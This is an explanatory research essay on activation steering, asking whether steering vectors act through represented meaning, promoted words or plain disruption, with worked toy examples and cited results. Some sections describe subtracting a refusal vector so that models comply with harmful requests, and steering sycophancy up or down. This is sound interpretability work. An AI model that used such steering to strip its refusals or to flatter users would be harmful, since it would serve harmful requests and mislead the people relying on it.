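# Whether activation steering works through represented meaning or through injected words

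## What activation steering is, and three explanations of why it works

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or changing the prompt. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, the intermediate values it computes between reading a text and choosing the next word. In an early demonstration, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love". They added the difference while a model completed the sentence "I hate you because", and the completion became a declaration of affection. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into contrastive activation addition (CAA), now the standard method, and tested it on seven behaviours,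 including refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user claims).

The researcher who builds a steering vector also labels it, and the label tends to shape how people interpret the result. If a vector labelled "what the user believes" changes a model's answers, the model may represent the user's belief and act on it, but the change could also have a more mundane cause. In an invented example, a researcher builds a vector labelled "the user is a beginner" and adds it while a chat model explains what a database index is. The answer becomes shorter and simpler, and words such as "simple" and "basics" appear more often.

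### How a language model arrives at its next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token of the input and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this process in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, the attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block then transforms the vector at the current position on its own. Neither block overwrites the stream. Each computes an output and adds it:

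h after the layer = h before the layer + what the layer computed from h

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector to a standard length (normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by the total turns them into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The next token depends on the logits at the last position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this is the only position with access to the whole input.

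Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a steering vector added at an early layer remains in the sum and reaches the unembedding unless a later layer cancels it. The stream also has the same width at every layer, so a researcher can apply the unembedding at an intermediate layer and see which tokens the stream's vector already favours there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives this as the basis of the logit lens, a common tool for inspecting activations.

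### Building a vector and adding it

To build the beginner vector, the researcher writes a few hundred pairs of messages, such as "I started learning this last week. What does a foreign key do?" and "I have run databases for ten years. What does a foreign key do?" She runs the model on each, records the residual stream h at one chosen layer and at the last token, and subtracts one average from the other:

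v = average h over the beginner messages − average h over the expert messages

The steering vector is a difference of means. Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts per vector, while Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds to reduce noise by averaging.

The second operation takes place while the model answers a new question. At the chosen layer and token positions, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where the coefficient α sets the strength of the change and a negative α reverses its direction. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, including that of each new token.

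From there αv can affect the output by two routes. Ferrando and colleagues show that the logits are a sum of contributions from every component that has written to the stream. If one leaves the normalisation aside, it follows that

change in logits = U(αv) + U(changes in what the later layers add)

where U is the unembedding. The first term is the direct route: v passes up the stream unaltered, and the unembedding converts it into higher or lower scores for particular tokens. The second term covers everything that later layers compute differently because they receive h + αv in place of h. Most of the disagreement about steering concerns the size of these two terms and, even more, what goes on inside the second.

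### What else the contrast puts into the vector

The beginner messages differ from the expert messages in more than the user's experience. They contain words like "learning" and "started", and they are probably shorter and use fewer technical terms. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note that the two sides of a contrast often differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing, so the vector may encode these instead of the intended concept. When they generate prompts automatically, they discard any pair whose two clue lists differ in length by more than two tokens.

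Why this happens is easy to see under the linear representation hypothesis, the proposal that models encode many properties of a text as directions in activation space. Suppose an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each weighted by how strongly the text has the property. Subtracting the averages then leaves every property in v in proportion to the gap between its two averages. Properties that are equally common on both sides cancel. Using more pairs gets rid of random noise, but a systematic difference in length survives however many pairs there are. (The hypothesis is itself only partly true. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, judges it almost certainly false as a claim about all features and a useful approximation for some.)

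CAA tries to deal with this by using two prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, A or B. Panickssery and colleagues argue that this cancels the confounding variables. Yet they report that the activations always separate by letter, whatever the behaviour, and that separation by behaviour emerges only about a third of the way through the layers. The letter's effect therefore cancels out in the average only if A and B stand for the target behaviour about equally often.

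Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. So the form of the prompts affects the vector, and successful steering is not enough to identify one direction as the model's representation of a behaviour.

Another confound is harder to remove because it follows from the concept itself, and matching the prompts for length and wording doesn't help. By the last token of a beginner's message, the model may already have begun to compute a simple reply. The difference of means then includes this preparation, such as a tendency towards an opening like "Let's start with the basics", as well as whatever marks the user's level.

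### A readable property need not be a used one

Before steering became common, researchers usually relied on probes for evidence that a model represents something. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. If a probe could tell beginners from experts in 95 per cent of conversations, the information would be in the residual stream, but the model might not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe and the model separately and the probe's accuracy shows only a correlation, not whether the property affects the model's predictions. He cites experiments in which probes could learn to predict a linguistic property even though the training data made it useless for the model's task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the interpretability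 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge caution about what can be concluded from the presence of information in a network.

There is also a geometrical reason why a direction that reads a concept well may steer poorly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the difference of means, Δμ, with the direction that a standard linear probe uses, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ describes how activations vary within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, and more weight to directions in which they vary little, where a small difference between classes is easy to detect. This helps classification but has no bearing on whether later layers respond to the direction.

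Two papers report measurements that support this. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. The probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, while steering with them improved by a median of 17 per cent in Llama models and 118 per cent in Gemma models. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how a Llama model handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the activations reached a steering score of only 0.156 and also produced refusals and repetition. An average of several probes separated the activations less well but reached 0.530.

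Steering is stronger evidence than probing in one respect, because it intervenes on the model. Turner and colleagues take its success to show that models use the information in question. Strictly, the intervention establishes only that adding v caused the change. It is still unknown which of the things contained in v caused it, and how.

### Three explanations of the simpler answer

On the word-promotion explanation, the beginner vector changes behaviour by raising the probability of particular tokens. In the simplest case, v points partly along the direction that the unembedding associates with "simple", so adding αv directly raises that token's logit at every step. A rise of 2 in one logit multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4, which takes a probability of 1 per cent to about 7 per cent. Once the reply contains "In simple terms", the model is likely to continue in simple language, because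 texts with that phrase usually do. So a few promoted words could make the whole answer elementary without changing anything the model represents about the user. When Turner and colleagues added a vector for weddings, the tokens that gained most in probability were mainly wedding words, which is the first step of this process.

According to the disruption explanation, the effect of steering does not depend on the content of the vector. Each block normalises the stream before processing it, so adding a vector weakens h. If αv is as long as h and perpendicular to it, rescaling the sum to the original length leaves h at 71 per cent of its former strength; if αv is twice as long, at 45 per cent. A random vector of that length does the same. Later layers then process a weaker signal, with activations of a kind that was rare in training. The model might ignore the details of the question and give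 a short, generic reply, which a grader who scores simplicity would count as a success. Steering often causes some loss of quality. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text, and in the sentiment experiments of Turner and colleagues disfluency rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

According to the represented-meaning explanation, the model normally computes something like the user's level of expertise from what the user writes and keeps it in the residual stream. This value later affects whether the model defines a term, which example it gives, and whether it mentions that an index slows down writing to the database. On this account, adding v changes the value, and the later computation proceeds as if the user had said, "I'm new to this." Turner and colleagues speculated similarly that their method changes the model's active mixture of goals and priorities.

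This explanation can be right about the mechanism even if the label is wrong. The value that v changes might represent "write simply" when the label is "the user is a beginner". Either would lead to the same answer to the question about indexes, but the results could differ if the user asks for help with a technical abstract for specialists. A model that writes simply would simplify the abstract, while a model that represents the user as a beginner could leave the abstract technical and explain its terms to the user separately.

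The three explanations make different predictions about four changes to the experiment. The first replaces v with a random norm-matched vector (one of equal length), a control that *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses to measure the effect of perturbation itself. The second sets the logits of the related words so low that the model never picks them. The third lowers α. The fourth keeps v but asks the model for something else.

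| Change to the experiment | Word promotion predicts | Disruption predicts | Represented meaning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random vector of equal norm replaces v | No simpler answers; other, unrelated tokens gain probability | Shorter, vaguer answers, much as with v | No simpler answers |
| "Simple", "basics" and similar words become unavailable | Most of the effect disappears, or moves to near-synonyms | Little change | The content stays elementary, in other words |
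| The dose falls | The words thin out gradually as their logits sink | The effect fades as the text recovers its coherence | The effect persists at doses that leave the text fluent |
| The next request changes, for instance to "Write me a quiz" or "Which of these two books should I buy?" | The same words appear, whether or not they fit | Answers get worse on every request, regardless of the user's level | Choices suit a beginner: an easy quiz, the introductory book |

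No single row in the table is enough to choose between the three explanations. Comparing against a random vector can distinguish disruption from the other two explanations, but it can't distinguish those two from each other. Banning words is an imperfect test, because a vector that favours "simple" probably also favours "easy" and "straightforward", and nobody can list every related word. The test in the last row is the most informative about the user, because a good book recommendation may contain none of the promoted words.

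### Shares of an effect, and the meaning of words

More than one explanation may account for the effect. For example, the beginner vector might raise a simplicity score by 20 points, or by 11 when the related words are banned, while a random vector of the same length raises it by 4. A rough estimate would attribute 4 points to disruption, 9 to the banned words, and the remaining 7 to something else, perhaps a changed value for the user's level. This estimate assumes that the parts add up, which a network with non-linear layers does not guarantee, and the 7 points may include the effect of promoted words that the ban missed. The shares can also change with the steering strength.

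Words and representations also overlap, because models represent what words mean. Wang and colleagues built vectors for 15 common nouns from lists of clues that never name the word. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", for example, they contrasted "money, finance, teller, account" with "money, finance, bonds, reserve". For comparison, they also built vectors by subtracting the model's raw input vectors for the words themselves. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clue vectors scored 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2 for moving sentences towards the target, against 0.43 for the raw word vectors, and did far less damage to fluency. Some of that gap may arise because a vector from the input layer fits badly into a middle one, though Wang and colleagues found no layer or steering strength at which the raw vectors worked well. In one example, the raw vector produced the right word in the wrong sense. Given the opening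 "The government moved public reserves to the", the clue vector produced "bank for safekeeping", and the raw vector "bank of the river, away from the rising flood".

A steering vector for "beginner" could carry the full meaning of the word and still work only by making related words more likely. To support the claim that the model represents the user as a beginner, the effect has to depend on later computation that uses the changed activation as information about the user and selects the content of the answer accordingly.

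## How a steering vector raises the probability of related words

Word promotion is the easiest of the three explanations to express mathematically, because a few matrix multiplications connect the steering vector to the score of a word such as "simple".

### From the vector to the logits

Take a model in which only one layer follows the point where the researcher adds v. (The coefficient α is part of v here, to keep the formulas short.) That layer receives h + v in place of h. If v is small, the layer's output changes by roughly Gv, where G is the matrix of the layer's derivatives: it gives the change in each output number per unit of change in each input number. The layer adds its output to what it received, so the stream leaves it changed by v + Gv. This equals (I + G)v, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. A second layer does the same to the result:

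(I + G₂)(I + G₁)v = v + (G₁ + G₂ + G₂G₁)v

However many layers follow, the change in the residual stream at the end of the model is still v plus some matrix M times v, or (I + M)v.

The final normalisation comes next, and Gupta (2026), in *The Depth of Deception Steering*, derives the correction it requires. Normalisation divides the stream by its overall size, so the same change counts for less when the stream is large. It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and it cancels most of whatever part of the change points along the stream itself, since that part only makes the stream longer or shorter. If W is the unembedding with this correction folded in, then

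change in logits ≈ W(I + M)v = Wv + WMv

Wv is the direct path and WMv the indirect path. The formula is a first-order approximation and gets worse as v grows.

A toy model with two coordinates illustrates the two paths. Let the row of W for "simple" be (1, 0), so the word's logit equals the first coordinate, and let v be (3, 4). The direct path adds 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3 to the logit of "simple". Suppose a later layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first. Then Mv is (2, 0), and the indirect path adds another 2 to the logit.

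Even an increase of 2 in a token's logit raises its probability from 1 per cent to 6.9 per cent. If "simple" would fit in twenty places in an answer, and these are treated as independent, the chance that it appears at least once rises from 18 to 76 per cent. A token that starts at 0.01 per cent only reaches 0.07 per cent, and its chance of appearing in twenty places stays below 2 per cent. A constant push on a word therefore has visible effects mainly where the word was already plausible. This means that plain word promotion can change the text only in fitting contexts, which can make a vector look as if it responds to meaning.

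The direct path also exists only at the token positions where the researcher adds v. If she adds it near the beginning of a text, it can reach the last position, where the model predicts the next token, only through attention. Its whole effect on the next token is then indirect, but the promoted words can be just as obvious, as an early experiment with weddings showed.

### Wedding words in GPT-2-XL

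Turner and colleagues subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations for a blank space from its activations for "weddings", then added the difference back into the model as a steering vector. GPT-2-XL is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. They sampled 300,000 web documents and classed a document as wedding-related if it contained any of nine words, including "bride", "groom", "married" and "honeymoon". Steering lowered the model's perplexity, which falls when a model assigns a text higher probability, on sentences about weddings and hardly changed it on other sentences. When they added the vector at the most effective layer and had the model generate text, more than 90 per cent of its completions contained a wedding word, against about 2 per cent without steering.

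Both of these measure word probability. Perplexity on a sentence about a bride falls when "bride" becomes more likely, whatever the reason. The results therefore show only that the vector promotes wedding words where they fit and does little harm elsewhere. Single-token measurements also show it promoting wedding words. On the prompt "I'm excited because I'm going to a", the token "wedding" accounted for over thirty times as much of the change in the model's predictions as the runner-up, "br", the first piece of "bridal". Since the team had added the vector at the start of the prompt, attention must have carried the effect to the last position.

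The team considered whether a steering vector just injects an extra token, as if someone had typed "weddings" at the start of the text, and tested this by typing the word there. On wedding sentences, the vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 and the typed word multiplied it by 0.890, so both made wedding text more likely by about the same amount. On sentences about the shipping industry, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged (a factor of 0.994), while the typed word raised it by 13 per cent. The team concluded that steering is not the same as adding a token to the prompt.

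Another version of the test used a vector for anger, made by subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" just before layer 20. If the vector were only a pair of tokens, the difference between the model's input vectors for those two words should work as well. Adding that difference at layer 20 barely made the text angrier. A difference taken just before layer 2 worked better, and lengthening it to match the original vector helped further, but it was still less effective than the original. The vector evidently includes what the first twenty layers compute from the word "Anger".

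These tests show whether the model reacts as if it had *read* an extra word, but word promotion is a claim about what the model *writes*. A vector can differ in every respect from a typed token and still work by raising the logits of "wedding", "bride" and "ceremony". If anything, the contrast on the shipping sentences is what one would expect from a mild push on wedding words. Such a push would do no harm in a text where those words don't fit, whereas a stray "weddings" at the head of an article on freight is a misleading clue.

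The injection account fit one condition fairly well. When the team added a wedding vector at the end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", the model responded much as if the word "wedding" stood at that position. Four of the five most likely next tokens were "party", "ceremony", "dress" and "photographer", which commonly follow "wedding" but make no sense after "said".

### A sycophancy vector that points towards "agree"

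Researchers have also used the words that a vector favours as evidence for its label. In an online discussion of an early sycophancy vector, a reader suggested that the vector might merely make the model rely more on earlier text. This would also make the model agree more often with the person asking, because the test prompts described that person before the question. The researcher who built the vector thought this unlikely because the vector's dot product with the model's activations (a number that is large when two vectors point the same way) was strongly positive where those activations decoded to "sycophancy" and "agree", and strongly negative where they decoded to "truth" and "honesty".

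The alignment is a reasonable reply to the reader's objection, because we wouldn't expect a vector that only changed the use of context to line up with those words. But it doesn't distinguish represented meaning from word promotion. A vector that works by raising the logit of "agree" has to point towards "agree", so both explanations predict the alignment.

The researcher also found that, when asked whether it is better to sound good or to be correct, the steered model was more likely to prefer sounding nice. The negated vector had the opposite effect. This result is harder to dismiss because the question is new and the answer fits the vector's label. Still, the model had to choose between two short phrases, one with vocabulary close to "agree" and the other with vocabulary close to "truth". Shifting the probabilities of those words could alter its choice without any change in what the model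 values.

### An opening word that improves mathematics

The clearest case of word promotion comes from vectors that were trained rather than built by contrast. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze all the model's weights and trained a vector at one layer, starting from zeros, by reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems. They did this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

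In the Qwen model, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and the fully trained one. No layer follows, so M is zero and the vector can act only by the direct path. Its top token under the logit lens was "To". When Sinii and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with and without the vector on 1,000 problems, "To" also had the largest increases, nearly all at the first word of the answer. They then removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt, which raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Presumably the word commits the model to a sentence like "To solve this, we first find …", and the model then works through the problem in steps.

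The label "careful reasoning" would correctly describe the behaviour this vector produces but not the mechanism. Typing in the word the vector promotes revealed this, which no benchmark score would have done. The test is easy to run and suits any vector whose effect may depend on how a reply begins, including one labelled as what the user wants.

The result is weaker in Llama, where the last-layer vector gave a smaller gain and did not align closely with any one token. The tokens it promoted most were variants of "Step" and "final". Starting the answer with "Step" also helped in Llama, and it worked better than the vector when the model always picked the most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this is because the vector keeps raising the probability of the same tokens at every later position, where they don't help.

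The finding also doesn't extend to vectors at middle layers, where most people steer. Sinii and colleagues measured the average change that each vector caused in the stream at the end of the Qwen model. The vectors from all earlier layers produced fairly similar changes, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The change from the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 with theirs, so the earlier vectors mainly do something else.

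The vector one layer further back passes through only one more layer, so Sinii and colleagues could make it skip parts of that layer and measure how much accuracy was lost. In the Qwen model, more than half of the gain remained when the vector bypassed attention and entered only at the feed-forward block. When it bypassed the whole layer, much more of the gain disappeared, and the remaining effect resembled that of the last-layer vector. Part of the extra benefit over the last-layer vector therefore depends on what the feed-forward block does with the vector. Yet the visible effect was again a change in which tokens were likely. "To" became more likely at the start, "calculations" replaced "solution" in mid-sentence (which may have discouraged a premature ending), and line breaks and Python comment markers became more frequent.

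### Vectors built to swap one word for another

Word promotion is a side effect in these cases, but Wang and colleagues designed their clue vectors to produce it. The average score of 1.28 out of 2 came from sentences that already called for the target word, such as "bank". On sentences that called for the source word, such as "treasury", where the model has to swap in the target word, the clue vectors averaged 0.66 and raw word vectors averaged 0.21. On unrelated sentences, the clue vectors scored 0.18.

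Wang and colleagues infer from the low score on unrelated sentences that a vector acts only near its target concept. Some of this selectivity would arise even if the vector were added in the same way to every sentence, because its effect on probabilities depends on the logits that were there before. Sinii and colleagues make this point about their own vectors, which they add unconditionally. In a sentence about a vaccine appointment at the local …, "bank" starts with such a low probability that it can become several times more likely and still not be chosen. The contrast between the river bank and the financial one and a result with averaged vectors are better evidence that the clue vectors carry meaning. Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors from five source words and tested the average on related words that they had held back, replacing "remorse" with "guilt", for instance. It scored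 0.59, compared with 0.79 for the words used to build it and 0.23 for unrelated sentences.

They then applied the same method to behaviour. They built one vector for the word "refusal" against "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and another for "honest" against "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". For both, they used only word lists, with no examples of a model refusing or contradicting anyone. A language model graded the replies to harmful requests and to leading claims by users.

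| Llama 3.1 8B, scores from 0 to 2 | No steering | CAA vector | Vector from word clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, on harmful requests | 0.46 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Refusal, on harmless requests | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Honesty, on leading claims | 0.39 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| Disagreement, on reasonable opinions | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they picked the contrasting words by hand. If the results hold up, they count against treating successful steering of a behaviour as proof that the vector captured more than vocabulary, because the contrasting words produced better steering than examples of the behaviour did.

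They are also hard to explain with the simplest version of word promotion. A vector that only raised the logit of "refusal" would make the model talk about refusals, but this one made it refuse. If the vector works by promoting words, these must be the words people use when refusing, such as "can't" and "sorry", and something in the later layers must link "refusal" to them. That link could be a representation of refusing as an act, or a much shallower association between the noun and the phrases that tend to occur near it.

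### Where the logit lens predicts success

If steering worked mainly through Wv, we could predict which vectors would succeed from how well they align with the correct output tokens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tests this in five models on 24 families of questions, each with two possible single-token answers. The results at first seem to support the prediction strongly. The paper applies the logit lens to the activations at each layer and counts how often the correct answer is the top token. Peak accuracy ranked the families in nearly the same order as steering success, with rank correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, questions about continents had a peak accuracy of 0.70, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points. Questions about odd and even numbers had peaks below 0.05, and steering typically changed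 the probability by less than one percentage point.

The vector's direct effect on the target token (the relevant entry of Wv) also predicted steering success, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.84 across three models. In Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could extract information about the answers from the middle layers, but the logit lens could not, and steering there had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, where the unembedding could decode the answer.

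These tasks, though, define success as a rise in the probability of one token, so they could only have measured word promotion. In a demonstration in the same paper, refusal steering did work at the middle layer of a small Llama model. Gupta also cites work by Mohammed Suhail B. Nadaf on function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task to make a model perform it. According to Gupta, these vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens fails to decode the intended output at any intermediate layer. The direct path therefore explains much about one-word answers to factual questions but less about behaviour over a whole reply.

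### Related words that appear only after the later layers

A study of refusal gives a reason to doubt that an effect with no visible trace in Wv must involve something deeper than words. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built a refusal vector from the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. They added it to make three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B) refuse harmless requests, subtracted it to make them comply with harmful ones, and traced how it travelled through the layers.

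An attention block consists of several heads. Each head computes weights, called the attention pattern, that determine which earlier positions it reads from. It also passes the content of those positions through a fixed matrix and adds the weighted sum to the current position, a route called the value path. A steering vector could work through either. It might make the heads put more weight on the dangerous words in a request, or it might change the content they add to the current position.

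Cheng and colleagues ran the model twice at each step, once without steering and once with it. They imposed the attention weights from the unsteered run on the steered one, so the vector could not change which tokens any head attended to. This shifted the models' compliance rate by only 8.83 percentage points on average. Freezing the value path instead shifted it by 64 points, which eliminated most of the steering effect. Removing the vector from the input to the feed-forward blocks shifted it by 45 points. The vector evidently has little effect on where the heads attend and changes what the heads and feed-forward blocks write into the residual stream.

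Cheng and colleagues add the vector at every position, so a head's value path picks it up wherever the head attends. The head multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, and the result points in the same direction for every prompt. One can therefore compute this output from v alone, without running the model, and apply the logit lens to it. Removing just this contribution from the heads' input caused a 47-point drop, so it accounts for nearly three quarters of the value path's effect.

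For one of their Gemma vectors, which they had trained on examples of refusal, the logit lens on the raw vector returned scraps like "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". After the same vector had passed through single heads, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding", "never" and "integrity", as well as "wouldn" and "don", the first pieces of "wouldn't" and "don't". The difference-of-means vector in Llama was equally unreadable in its raw form and equally suggestive once they had decomposed it. (They chose the words on display from each head's top 20 and reversed the sign of one head, so the lists are illustrations more than measurements.)

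In the notation above, Wv contained no recognisable words about refusing, but WMv did. The toy model can show the same pattern. If v is (0, 4), the direct path adds nothing to the logit of "simple", but the indirect path adds 2. An effect that travels through later layers can therefore still be word promotion, with heads that map the vector to the same words whatever the request is about.

I don't think this proves that refusal steering only promotes words. Models rarely use "forbidding" when they refuse a request, so it looks more like a description of the request's content, which later blocks could use. The word fragments "wouldn" and "don" fit better with the vector promoting the actual wording of a refusal. The feed-forward blocks matter almost as much as the heads' direct reading of the vector, but Cheng and colleagues did not examine what those blocks do with the vector. They also studied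 only one concept, at one layer per model, and refusals are unusual because they tend to open with stock phrases.

Another of their findings further weakens the logit lens as a guide to how a raw vector works. In Gemma and Llama, they compared the difference-of-means vector with two vectors trained in different ways. The directions were not very similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but the vectors acted through largely the same connections. The sets of important connections overlapped by about 90 per cent, and those found for one vector could carry most of the effect of another. So a vector that the logit lens decodes as nonsense may produce the same effect through the same connections as one that it decodes into words describing the behaviour.

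### Removing chosen words from the vector

Gupta proposes a way to measure how much of a steering effect depends on the direct promotion of particular words. One picks a list of words and removes from v the component that lies along their rows in W. For a single row r, the remainder is

v′ = v − ((v · r) / (r · r)) r

If v = (3, 4) and the row for "simple" is r = (1, 0), then v · r is 3 and r · r is 1, so v′ = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4). The direct path now adds nothing to "simple". For a longer list of words, the method removes the component of v that lies in the span of all their rows. The list cannot cover the whole vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, the rows for the 32,000 tokens span all 4,096 dimensions of the stream, so only the zero vector has no direct effect on any token.

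The researcher then steers with v′ in place of v and takes a ratio:

ρ = (score with v′ − score without steering) / (score with v − score without steering)

If the beginner vector raises a simplicity score from 40 to 60, and the version without "simple", "basics" and a few dozen similar words raises it to 55, then ρ is 15/20, or 0.75.

Gupta designed the test for deception vectors, using a word list that includes "lie", "trick", "deceive", "true", "honest" and "frank". If the vectors work by direct promotion, ρ should be close to zero and fall further as the list grows, and the steering should fail in languages and registers that use other words. If they work through later layers, ρ should lie between 0.5 and 1, hardly depend on the list, and persist under paraphrase and translation. Gupta expects a result in between. The manuscript reports no measurements, and no results for deception vectors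 seem to have appeared as of October 2026. An earlier code project by Hugh van Deventer, which Gupta credits, applies a similar test to sentiment in Gemma 2 9B.

A low ratio would be less conclusive than it seems, because later layers use the removed component as well as the unembedding. In the toy example, the first coordinate might both set the logit of "simple" and tell a later layer the user's level. Removing (3, 0) would then delete the word and the meaning together, and ρ would drop even though the model had been using the meaning. Removal also shortens the vector, here from length 5 to length 4, and a shorter vector steers less even if the words played no role. Removing the rows of an equal number of unrelated words would give a rough estimate of this length effect, provided it shortened the vector by a similar amount.

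A high ratio can also mislead, because the projection removes the vector's direct effect only on the listed words. If the row for "easy" is (0, 1), then v′ still adds 4 to its logit, and the answer is simple but uses different words. Gupta acknowledges this and recommends reporting the direct effect on unlisted tokens and compiling the list in several ways: by hand, from the tokens whose probabilities differ most between honest and deceptive text, and from a classifier. The arithmetic also assumes small changes, and the final normalisation makes it less accurate when the vector is long.

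The larger problem is that Gupta treats the indirect path as the deep one. The refusal study shows that this does not follow. With v′ = (0, 4), the later layer in the toy model still writes (2, 0) into the stream, which still raises the probability of "simple" from 1 to 7 per cent. Measured by the logit of that word, ρ would be 2/5, or 0.4, and all of it would be word promotion. Even the prediction about translation is less decisive than it looks, because later layers might turn a general direction for lying into words in whichever language the model is writing.

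Banning the words at the output stops the vector from producing any listed word by either path. Like the projection, the ban misses synonyms, but it leaves the vector unchanged, so later layers can still read the same information from it. The two methods therefore complement each other, and a simplicity score that persisted under both would be hard to attribute to the listed words.

Gupta also defines a second ratio, which compares how far v′ and v shift the probabilities of the honest words relative to the deceptive ones, and counts a high value as support for the deep account. A high value seems more useful as evidence against that account, because if the words still shift after the projection, the later layers are promoting them and the indirect path has the same effect as the direct one. The strongest evidence against word promotion would be a high ratio for behaviour and a low ratio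 for words. In the beginner example, the steered model would still recommend the introductory book even though "simple", "basics" and their synonyms were no more likely than before.

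## Whether the effect follows the meaning or the answer label

Many steering experiments use multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the letter itself affects how well a vector works. They built CAA vectors for a wide range of behaviours in two chat models and measured how much each vector raised the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour, relative to the other answer. For some behaviours, the vector had the opposite effect on almost half of the questions, partly because of the answer format. A vector for accepting a changed goal worked better when the matching answer was B, and one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. On yes-or-no questions, vectors generally worked better when the matching answer was "Yes".

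The size of the vector's effect depends on the answer letter, which Tan and colleagues called steerability bias. This is separate from the preference for some letters that models show without steering, which researchers can correct for. The bias appeared even though the training examples were split equally between the letters, so balancing evidently doesn't make the vector affect every question equally. Since A was always the first option and B the second, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of its position.

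### A vector built while C means "expected"

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues introduce Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, a test that separates the meaning of an answer from its label. Most of their experiments use NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For instance, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The prompt describes the situation, lists the options "A. taboo", "B. normal" and "C. expected", and ends with "Answer:".

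Gao and colleagues built a vector from taboo towards expected by subtracting the mean activation for taboo situations from the mean for expected ones, both taken at the end of such prompts. At that point a model that judges correctly is about to write C for the chef and A for the engineer. The vector can therefore contain the differences between expected and taboo, between C and A, and between the third row and the first. The standard CAA recipe varies the letters to avoid this, but they kept the letters fixed so that they would know which one had gone into the vector.

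They then kept the vector, its layer and its strength fixed, and changed only what the letters meant on new questions. Suppose A now means expected, B taboo and C normal. If the vector encodes the meaning, steering should raise A relative to B. If it encodes the letter, steering should raise C relative to A, even though C now means normal. Each effect is a change in the difference between two log probabilities, and one run of the model gives both. The first is the meaning effect (the paper's "semantic-label effect"), and the second is the old-letter effect (its "extraction-index effect").

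The table averages results over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families) and three contrasts: taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected. Gao and colleagues corrected each figure by subtracting the effect of random norm-matched vectors.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (as when the vector was built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
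| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the remapping described above, the vector raised the odds of the old target letter against the old source letter by a factor of about 20 (e^3.00), but lowered the odds of the right meaning against the wrong one by about a quarter. Someone who tested the vector only with the original letters would have seen a gain of 4.63 and could have reported strong control over the model's judgement of social norms.

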